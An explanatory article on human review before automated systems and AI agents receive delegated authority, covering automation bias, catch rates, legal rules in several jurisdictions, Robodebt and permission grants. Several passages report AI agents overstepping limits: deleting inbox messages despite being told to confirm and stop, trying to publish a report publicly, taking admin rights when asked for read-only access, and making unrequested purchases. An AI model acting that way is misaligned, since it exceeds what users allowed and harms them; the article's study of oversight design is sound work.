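# Human review before an automated system is given authority: how to design it and whether it works

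## What it means to review a system before giving it authority

In a human review before an automated system is given authority, a person examines the system and the evidence about it, then decides whether it may act for an organisation. The system may be a program that suspends benefit payments, or an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, sending messages or editing files. The reviewer grants or withholds delegated authority, which is permission for the system to take a class of actions that affect others, without a person deciding on each one.

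Such a review is a checkpoint if it must end in a recorded human decision before the authority takes effect or an action proceeds. The reviewer decides from a review file, which holds the statements and evidence available for that decision. Whether a checkpoint is worth having depends on whether the file can show what people know and don't know about the system, and whether reviewers decide better with such a file than without it. The answers to these two questions could easily differ, because even a careful file doesn't help a reviewer who signs it without reading it.

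A hypothetical city benefits office pays monthly income support. A program compares the income that claimants declare with employers' payroll records and flags any mismatch, and a caseworker reviews each flag before anyone loses money. The office is now considering letting the program suspend payments without a caseworker. The program itself would not need to change, but a flag that used to be a suggestion would now cut off money that people use for rent.

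Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, describe delegation as a transfer of authority to execute a task. They point out that it also transfers considerable discretion over how to do the task, because people's instructions are too loose to settle every step. For example, an instruction to suspend payments where income exceeds the limit leaves open which record counts when two disagree and how old a record may be. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, want delegation to include clear roles and boundaries, and to transfer responsibility and accountability as well as authority. Transferring responsibility and accountability fits the benefits office badly, because a program cannot answer to a claimant or a court, so somebody in the office has to.

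### Before the grant and after it

Much of the writing on human oversight concerns systems that are already running. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It accepts that oversight can happen before deployment, but treats real-time supervision as potentially the most consequential kind because the operator can still intervene before an output takes effect.

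That argument assumes an operator is there. The proposal in the benefits office would remove the caseworker from that role, so the earlier review decides whether anyone will fill it, what they will see and whether they can stop a suspension. In a similar example, EDPS says a welfare eligibility system should alert a human operator when a case is unclear, for instance when income records conflict with declared income, and hand over control where necessary. The city's program would act alone in those cases.

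A supervisor can also look at what the system is doing to a particular claimant, while someone reviewing the system before it is given authority must judge a whole class of future actions from test results, rules and perhaps some experience from another city.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of supervision after a system starts operating. Someone corrects individual outputs in real time, such as a radiologist who fixes an error in an AI-generated report. Developers monitor performance over longer periods and may retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses more common terms, in which a human is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring the system and handling exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives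 and reviewing aggregate performance. None of these terms quite describes the decision to let the system start.

An office that relies on supervision alone may miss its worst mistakes. Mittal and colleagues listed 23 kinds of delegation failure from Reddit posts and studied 73 experienced users of AI agents. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. These ratings are impressions, not measured detection rates, and people who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Review beforehand cannot replace supervision either, because payroll data and claimants' lives keep changing after the sign-off.

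### Four points at which to ask a person

An organisation can seek a person's approval at four points, each narrower in scope than the one before. The first and widest is deployment, when the person decides whether the program may suspend payments at all.

A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions. The office might allow suspensions where the claimant has confirmed a new job, refuse them for households with an open hardship claim, and ask about the rest. Yan (2026) studied rules like these, labelled "allow", "ask" and "never", in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* An "ask" rule leaves the decision to a person when the action comes up. If the office deployed its program with every rule set to "ask", it would have delegated nothing, because caseworkers would still decide each suspension.

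A rule also needs a mechanism to enforce it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Standing rules are popular where the software does enforce them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, a programming agent that runs commands on the user's computer, had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

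In plan approval, a person approves or refuses a proposed sequence of actions before it starts. In per-action approval, the person decides on each action as it comes up. Someone who checks every action can still miss a problem with the plan, because the information needed to judge an action may not be located in the action itself (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). Suppose the city's program updates a claimant's address from a payroll record, posts a request for payslips to the new address, and suspends the payment after three weeks without a reply. A caseworker who sees these steps on separate days will probably approve all of them. Someone who sees the whole sequence can notice that, if the payroll address is out of date, the claimant will lose the payment without ever having received the letter.

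It can also be unclear how much a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, calls for tools that let people distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole route to the goal. For example, forbidding an agent to read a password file is different from forbidding everything that would require the password. Likewise, the caseworker who blocks one suspension has not told the program to stop relying on payroll addresses.

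### Three kinds of statement in the file

Whichever point the office chooses, the reviewer depends on the file, which usually mixes established facts with assumptions. One way to keep them apart is to give every statement one of three statuses.

A sourced statement is one that the reviewer can find in an identified source. An example is "The payroll registry updates its records once a month (registry service agreement, section 4)." Calling a statement sourced means only that it appears in the source. It could still be wrong, for instance if the service agreement is out of date.

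In an interpretive statement, a named person or system draws an inference, estimate or judgement from sources and gives the reasoning. For example, the office's analyst might write, "Because the registry updates monthly, a claimant who has just lost a job may still appear employed for several weeks."

A statement is unresolved if the file does not settle it, because the evidence is missing or conflicting or because nobody has looked for it yet. An example is "How many current claimants are in that position is unknown; the office has not asked the registry."

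This three-way scheme combines existing practices such as citing sources, labelling judgements as judgements and keeping a list of open issues. It is not an established standard and is unlikely to appear under these names in a regulation or an auditor's manual.

### Automation bias

A review can fail even when the file is well marked if the reviewer relies on the system's output, or its silence, instead of checking the available evidence. This tendency is called automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces the usual definition to 1990s research on airline pilots, which divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong output. For example, a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist recommends it, although the cockpit instruments indicate otherwise. In an error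 of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, the autopilot gives no warning, and the pilot misses a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows.

Both errors can happen in a desk review. A reviewer in the benefits office makes an error of commission by approving the grant of authority because the program's automatic test summary reads "passed", even though the attached log lists wrongful suspensions. The reviewer makes an error of omission by never opening the log because the summary has no entry under "problems".

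Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where the person never consults the contradicting evidence, from strong automation bias, where the person has seen it and follows the system anyway. Putting the log on the first page of a file might prevent the weak form, but it can do little for a reviewer who has read the log and still believes the summary.

Either form requires that contradicting evidence was reasonably available to the reviewer. Jovchevski and colleagues count only information that a person with the expertise of the role could, with proper effort, recognise as contradictory. This excludes evidence that would take unreasonable effort to find and evidence that an impossible workload leaves no time to read. If the office puts the wrongful suspensions in a 600-page annex and allows the reviewer ten minutes, the office is at fault.

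Complacency is closely related to automation bias. It usually means that people detect fewer malfunctions when they oversee automation than when they do the task by hand. Complacency concerns watching, whereas automation bias concerns deciding, but Jovchevski and colleagues concede that their weak form of automation bias overlaps with complacency. People can also defer to a system under pressure, without overestimating it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but still preferred to use them, because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. All of these can look alike from the outside, and EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person formally decides but in effect follows the system.

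Justified trust in a system is hard to tell from bias. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something they cannot check in reasonable time. One could object that it also seems rational for a reviewer to defer against her own reading of the evidence if she is unsure of her judgement and has seen the system do well. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy, knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such people, and adopts its "high risk" label anyway. This answers the objection because the officer knew of a specific weakness that applied to the case. Their proposal to tell justified trust from bias by whether the decisions were correct is less convincing. A system that is right 99 times in 100 will still mislead a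 reasonable person on the hundredth, so one bad outcome proves little, and only a run of decisions can show whether the reliance was sound.

### Catch rate and false rejection rate

Over a run of decisions, the reviewer's aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A reviewer who distrusts every output fails at this, as does one who accepts every output. Each review has four possible outcomes, because the reviewer can accept or reject the proposal and the proposal can be right or wrong.

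| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal is faulty** | missed fault | catch |
| **Proposal is sound** | correct approval | false rejection |

The catch rate is the share of faulty proposals that reviewers reject (the top row). The false rejection rate is the share of sound proposals that they reject (the bottom row). Either rate can be badly misleading without the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, illustrates its measures with an overseer that rejects 99% of errors but also 58% of sound recommendations.

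Research papers usually call these two measures the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but not all papers define the terms the same way. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice. A high false-alarm rate in that paper therefore means too much trust, whereas in *Beyond Accuracy* it means too much suspicion.

The figure that organisations most often have to hand is neither of these. It is the approval rate, and it cannot reveal either one. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 proposals, 5 of them faulty. One rejects exactly the 5 faulty ones. The other passes all 5 and rejects 5 sound ones. Both have an approval rate of 95%, yet the catch rate is 100% for one and zero for the other. In general, if *p* is the share of proposals that are faulty, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false rejection rate, then

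approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*]

which leaves three unknowns behind one observed number.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask about a single action and reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Anthropic reads the 97% as a sign that many people click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. These explanations are plausible, but careful users would also approve 97% of prompts if 3% of the commands were bad. The 39% does not prove that people scrutinise plans well either, since they may reject a safe plan because they wanted something else.

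Measuring how many faults reviewers catch requires knowing in advance which proposals are faulty. One way is to place a known fault, called a seeded error, in the review material. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers this way by replacing one ordinary permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic ran the study in support of its own product, an automated check that replaces most of the prompts, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. The announcement also gives no false rejection rate for the testers. Even with these limits, the test produced a catch rate, which approval statistics alone could not have provided.

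With both rates in hand, it is possible to ask why a reviewer does well or badly. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory for this, a method for studying judgements on uncertain evidence. It separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell faulty from sound, from response bias, how readily the person reports a fault at all. Simple accuracy tends to mix the two, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. The usual formulas, with *C* and *F* as above, are

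sensitivity *d′* = Z(*C*) − Z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [Z(*C*) + Z(*F*)]

where Z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84). A reviewer who catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 20% of sound proposals has a *d′* of 1.68 and a *c* of 0. Another who catches only 50%, but wrongly rejects just under 5%, has the same *d′* and a *c* of 0.84. They are equally good at telling the two apart, and the second demands more evidence before rejecting.

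*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that such a shift can occur even when accuracy is about the same. In its experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before declaring a theme present. Their criteria were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working alone, while the exploring group showed no significant shift. Despite the word "bias" in the title, it is unclear whether the lower threshold was worse, because people working alone were very cautious, with a criterion of 1.16 where zero is neutral. The numbers do not transfer to approvals, since a hit in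 this experiment was a correctly spotted theme rather than a caught fault, but the method does. If a new review file merely made the benefits office's reviewers more nervous, they would catch more faults and wrongly reject more sound proposals, and *c* would fall while *d′* stayed the same.

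## Who may grant the authority, and what official rules require first

If the benefits office wants its program to suspend payments, somebody has to sign the approval. Who may sign, and what they must read first, depends on the city's location and the kind of program. Rules in the EU, Canada, the United States and Singapore all call for human involvement at some point, but much less often for evidence that the people involved would notice a mistake.

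### When a signature is not enough

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, may forbid granting the authority at all. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Cutting off income support would almost certainly have such an effect. The article allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Consent means little from people who need the money for rent, so an office in the EU would probably need a law that permits automatic suspension, and the director's signature could not replace that law.

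Keeping a caseworker at the end of the process does not always avoid the problem. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency whose scores lenders used when deciding on loans. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, interpret the ruling's test as whether the final decision rests decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible has full power to decide otherwise. On that reading, the office might already be making automated decisions if its caseworkers routinely confirm flags. It remains unclear how much human involvement is enough, and Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

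### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The Act covers only AI systems, which roughly means software that infers how to produce its outputs instead of following rules that people wrote in full. The city's program compares declared income with payroll records, so it might not be covered, but a program that learned from old cases which mismatches to act on probably would be.

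The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

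Nothing in this list requires a person to approve the system before it starts or each output it produces. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

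The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

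The main signature the Act requires is the provider's, on a declaration that the system conforms to the rules. For most uses that concern fundamental rights, the provider checks conformity itself. The closest equivalent to a review by the benefits office is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, which public bodies must complete before first use. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment covers the intended use, the people affected, the specific risks and the human oversight measures. An office can therefore describe its oversight in detail without testing whether anyone catches errors.

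These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places access to essential services in the 2027 group and gives that group's original date as 2 August 2026.

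Systems already in use before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The benefits office could therefore install an AI system in 2027 that only flags cases, then let it suspend payments a year later without altering its code. It is arguable whether that counts as a significant change in design, even though it is the change claimants would notice most.

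### Who has to deal with automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. The article requires the provider to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of the bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. A provider can change the interface and write warnings into the instructions, but it cannot control how tired the caseworkers are, how many cases they have, or whether their manager minds when they disagree with the program.

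Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading the two articles together. They reason that because Article 26 requires overseers to have the "necessary" training and support, and automation bias is important enough to be named in the Act, the deployer should also have to address the causes of that bias it controls. They call this reading plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

They also worry that providers will think a line in the manual about over-reliance is enough to meet their duty. They argue that it is not, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a measure whose effect nobody has checked cannot meet that standard. They add that the occurrence of automation bias could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed. This last claim is weaker, because people can know about automation bias and still defer to the system, so a provider could succeed at raising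 awareness without affecting the errors.

Enforcement would be difficult even under the broader reading. A single bad decision cannot show that the reviewer was biased, and re-creating the conditions in an experiment afterward would be expensive and slow. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at the training materials or check timestamps for suspiciously quick decisions.

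The right decision is also sometimes unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The provider's fairness rule requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest, but the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's percentage. If the parties disagree about whether she made a mistake, it would be hard to tell whether automation bias influenced her decision.

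A provider anxious about liability might also make overseers too distrustful of the system, for instance by filling the screen with warnings that its output may be wrong. The resulting false rejections would harm claimants and the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including other biases, and should hold both the provider and the deployer responsible. They mention testing each oversight arrangement empirically as a possible "gold standard" but doubt that legislators would impose the expense.

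### Canada, the United States and Singapore

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019, is more specific about who must approve a system. It applies to federal departments and covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI. Before a system goes live, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels by how serious and reversible its effects could be. From the second level up, an expert must review the system. At the third level, the department's most senior official must approve its operation, and at the fourth, the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must. At those two levels, a human must also make the final decision in each case.

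The placement therefore determines whether a department can delegate. If the directive applied to the benefits office, a low score would allow the program to suspend payments alone, while a high score would keep the caseworker involved. But the department answers the questionnaire itself, and a missed rent payment can appear reversible in its answers because the office can pay the money back later.

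In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, agencies must test it and complete an impact assessment, which includes a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. They must also train and assess its operators, arrange suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if, for example, it would seriously impede critical operations. The duty to assess operators comes close to requiring proof that they can catch the system's errors, but the memorandum does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

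Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and covers agents that plan and act over several steps. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deployment, to allocate responsibility among the people involved, and to require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. Because of automation bias, it also advises them to check whether the human oversight still works.

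| | Who decides | What must come first | Must anyone show that reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | Legislators, or the person affected by consent or contract | A legal basis for fully automated decisions | No |
| **EU AI Act** | Provider declares conformity; deployer assigns overseers | Conformity and, for public bodies, a rights assessment | Not expressly; oversight must be "effective" |
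| **Canada's directive** | Senior official or ministers at the upper two levels | Published impact assessment; expert review from the second level | No |
| **US memorandum** | The agency; its chief AI officer can grant waivers | Testing, impact assessment and internal review | In part; agencies must train and assess operators |
| **Singapore's framework** | The organisation | Limits on the agent and a division of responsibility | Advised, but voluntary |

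### What the rules take for granted

Most of these requirements assume that a competent person with formal authority will use it well. EDPS lists twelve assumptions of this kind that it considers flawed:

- About the system: that it will only meet the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over to a person when something unusual comes up.
- About people and systems together: that automation leaves human judgement unaffected; that a decision with a human supervisor is not automated; that the operator has the authority to disagree; that a human and a machine combined do better; that the operator has a workable way to override the system; that explanations improve oversight; and that oversight can make up for a system's defects.
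- About the operator: that she knows what to do, is able to do it, and intends to protect the people affected.

EDPS describes a program that Poland's employment services used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisors could formally override the program, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. EDPS also describes the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

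Both cases would have passed a check for human involvement alone. EDPS chose its examples to illustrate failure, so they cannot show how often oversight fails, but they suggest questions to settle before giving a system authority. For example, the director of the benefits office could ask whether a caseworker who blocks ten suspensions in a morning will have to justify this to her manager. EDPS also proposes a useful default for systems that only make recommendations. If operators rely heavily on those recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it acted alone.

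### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green took the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human input to be "meaningful". His first objection was that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. This objection depends on experiments that measure how often reviewers accept a system's mistakes.

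His second objection follows from the first. Even if the overseer can't catch the errors, the policy gives the public a reason to believe that someone will. An agency can then adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm that it could not otherwise have defended, and when harm occurs, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who should have stopped it. The oversight rule is then worse than no rule, because without it the agency would have to defend the algorithm directly.

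Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question, and give empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. A benefits office, for example, would need to explain why a mismatch between two records is a good enough reason to stop a payment. If it relied on caseworkers as a safeguard, it would have to test whether they catch wrongful suspensions, perhaps by planting errors in the cases they review. It might then take the results to the city council for approval.

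One objection is that the proposal holds the algorithm to a standard the existing process never had to meet. Caseworkers also suspend payments wrongly, and the office has probably never measured how often. If proof is expensive, a small office may keep a bad manual process because nobody requires evidence for it. A short trial can also mislead, because caseworkers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than they will six months later. These are reasons to measure the old process too and to repeat the test after the grant, but not to rely on a safeguard the office has never tested.

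### What a signature can still do

More basically, catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles for a human in an automated process, including correcting mistakes, bearing responsibility, giving a decision legitimacy, and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. A reviewer who catches few errors might still be useful in some of the other roles.

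Accountability is perhaps the strongest of these reasons, because an official who expects to answer for the decision may ask harder questions before she signs. But the wrong person may be asked to sign. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system that she barely controlled. A caseworker who must clear 200 suspensions a day is in that position, so the signature should come from the director who set that workload.

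A human decision-maker also gives claimants someone to argue with. When a decision is automated under the GDPR's contract or consent exceptions, people have the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. If the system relied on an old payroll record, a claimant who lost her job last week needs to reach someone who can accept that she is no longer employed. Approval of the system helps her only if it requires the office to provide such a person before her rent is due.

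Caseworkers may also know things that are not in the file, for instance that a large local employer always sends its payroll records late. This is a good argument for involving them before the system is given authority, while the rules can still change. It is a weaker argument for having them approve suspensions one at a time, because then the knowledge helps only if they remember it in each case.

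Laux and Ruschemeier suggest another possible defence, that the AI Act may tolerate some human error in order to keep decisions with people. That preference is coherent, though a claimant who loses her rent money through such an error might not share it. Green objects to treating the overseer as a safeguard against errors without evidence that the overseer prevents them, and none of these arguments really addresses that objection. An office can keep the human signature for accountability without counting it as protection until somebody has measured whether it reduces errors.

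### Robodebt

Senior decision-makers approved Australia's Robodebt scheme on the basis of incomplete documents. The scheme looked for overpaid welfare by comparing the income recipients had reported with tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. When a recipient did not supply details, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

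Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She therefore appears to have hidden income and receives a demand for money she does not owe.

EDPS uses the Robodebt scheme to illustrate its last assumption, that operators intend to protect the people affected. It says staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the failure began before the first notice went out.

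In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging people's income might not be consistent with social security law. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had proposed the idea. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, was briefed that the plan would need changes to law and policy, and he asked for it to be developed further. A few weeks later, Cabinet ministers received the plan with a statement that it needed no new legislation. The proposal did not explain that the scheme would average people's income.

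The Commission found that no change to the plan had removed the legal problem. It concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the warning had disappeared. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Morrison rejected the findings about him and said he had relied on his officials' advice.

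The people who approved this scheme were ministers answerable to parliament. The second part of Green's proposal would require testing whether compliance staff could spot a faulty notice. Such a test might have exposed the averaging, but it would not have settled whether the debts were lawful. The first part, a public justification for using the method at all, would have had a better chance of doing so, because lawyers outside the government could have read it. A law limited to AI might not have covered this one, because the scheme's central calculation was a division by 26.

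The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that one such debt was invalid. In 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government services, under which agencies would open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems.

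## Choosing what to authorise and how often to ask

The ministers who approved Robodebt read a proposal that did not say how debts would be calculated. A written grant of authority should show the person signing it what the system will do, and let a caseworker check a year later whether the system has exceeded that authority. There is little established practice to follow. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed systems for giving permissions to AI agents with five commercial agents, and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. They note that many recent designs apply one policy to every user of a product, although users' needs differ. A benefits office that accepts its vendor's default settings has the same problem, because the vendor did not write them for the city's payroll registry.

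### What a grant contains

For the hypothetical benefits office, a first draft might look like this.

| Term | Draft for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| **Permitted actions** | Suspend a monthly payment and send the standard notice. The program may not close a claim or change an address. |
| **Limits** | At most 40 suspensions a day, and none for households with an open hardship claim |
| **Data** | Declared income, and payroll records updated in the last 30 days |
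| **Duration** | Six months, or until the registry changes how it updates its records |
| **Reversibility** | 14 days' notice before a payment stops; a caseworker can restore it the same day |
| **Revocation** | The director can end the grant; any team leader can pause it |

It is easy to permit too much. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had allowed the agent to run any shell command, and another 43% had allowed it to run any program in a language such as Python. Permission to run any Python program is almost as broad, because such a program can delete files or send data anywhere.

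Describing actions by their consequences helps avoid this. Yan grouped the tools an agent might use into everyday categories, such as spending money or deleting something, so that one rule could cover many tools. A language model sorted the tools into these categories using only their names, descriptions and input formats, and Yan compared its answers with labels from three human annotators. In a simulation of "never" rules, the model let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and blocked 4% that it should have left alone. The benefits office has fewer tools to sort, but it should still test whether each prohibition actually stops the program.

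Limits work better when they specify amounts and recipients. Anthropic describes one of its agents that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Permission to "share the report" arguably covers that site, which permission to "put the report on the finance drive" would not. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both agents.

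That automated check is part of auto mode, a setting in which a language model approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Its configuration is a fairly good model for a grant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three parts that users can edit: a list of the systems that count as internal, more than twenty rules about what to block, and a few narrow exceptions. By default, only the project the user is working on counts as internal, and anything the agent does on its own initiative counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The office could adopt the same default and treat anything the grant doesn't cover as unauthorised.

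Whether an action can be reversed depends on its effects outside the software. The office can restore a payment in a minute, but that does not cancel a late fee or an eviction notice, so the 14 days' notice protects claimants better than the restore button. Yan suggests a similar safeguard for agents, a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action before it runs. A notice period gives the claimant, as well as the caseworker, time to have the action cancelled.

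A grant can also pause automatically. If auto mode blocks three of an agent's actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The benefits program could similarly pause whenever caseworkers reverse three suspensions in a week, so a team leader would not have to notice the pattern. Widening the grant should be much harder. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file cannot switch auto mode on, so someone who downloads a stranger's code does not also accept the stranger's choice of permissions. For the same reason, a routine software update from the vendor should not be able to raise the office's limit of 40 suspensions.

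### Standing rules that settle little

A standing rule spares people a later decision only if the rule is "allow" or "never". Yan's experiment, run in August 2026, suggests that people seldom write such rules when they can choose "ask" instead.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other 7 went beyond the user's requests, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

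Yan compared three permission designs. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had already allowed 8 harmless actions, and participants decided on the remaining 10, which included all 7 cases of overreach. The third group first wrote one rule for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information), then decided on any actions their rules sent back to them.

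| | Per-action approval | Model review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Overreach blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| **Overreach approved when the participant was asked** | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| **Prompts per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Total time, including writing rules** | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in every group allowed most of the required actions. Standing rules cut prompts by about 40%, but it is uncertain whether they saved time.

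The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The rules applied to 245 overreaching actions. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Under this design, the assistant therefore carried out 148 overreaching actions, 133 of them with a participant's approval.

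Broad categories partly explain why people chose "ask". "Spending money" covered both an airport ride that the user had requested and a lounge pass that nobody had mentioned, so neither "allow" nor "never" fitted. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for actions that touched private data, all of which were overreach. They could not know in advance that "never" would block only overreach.

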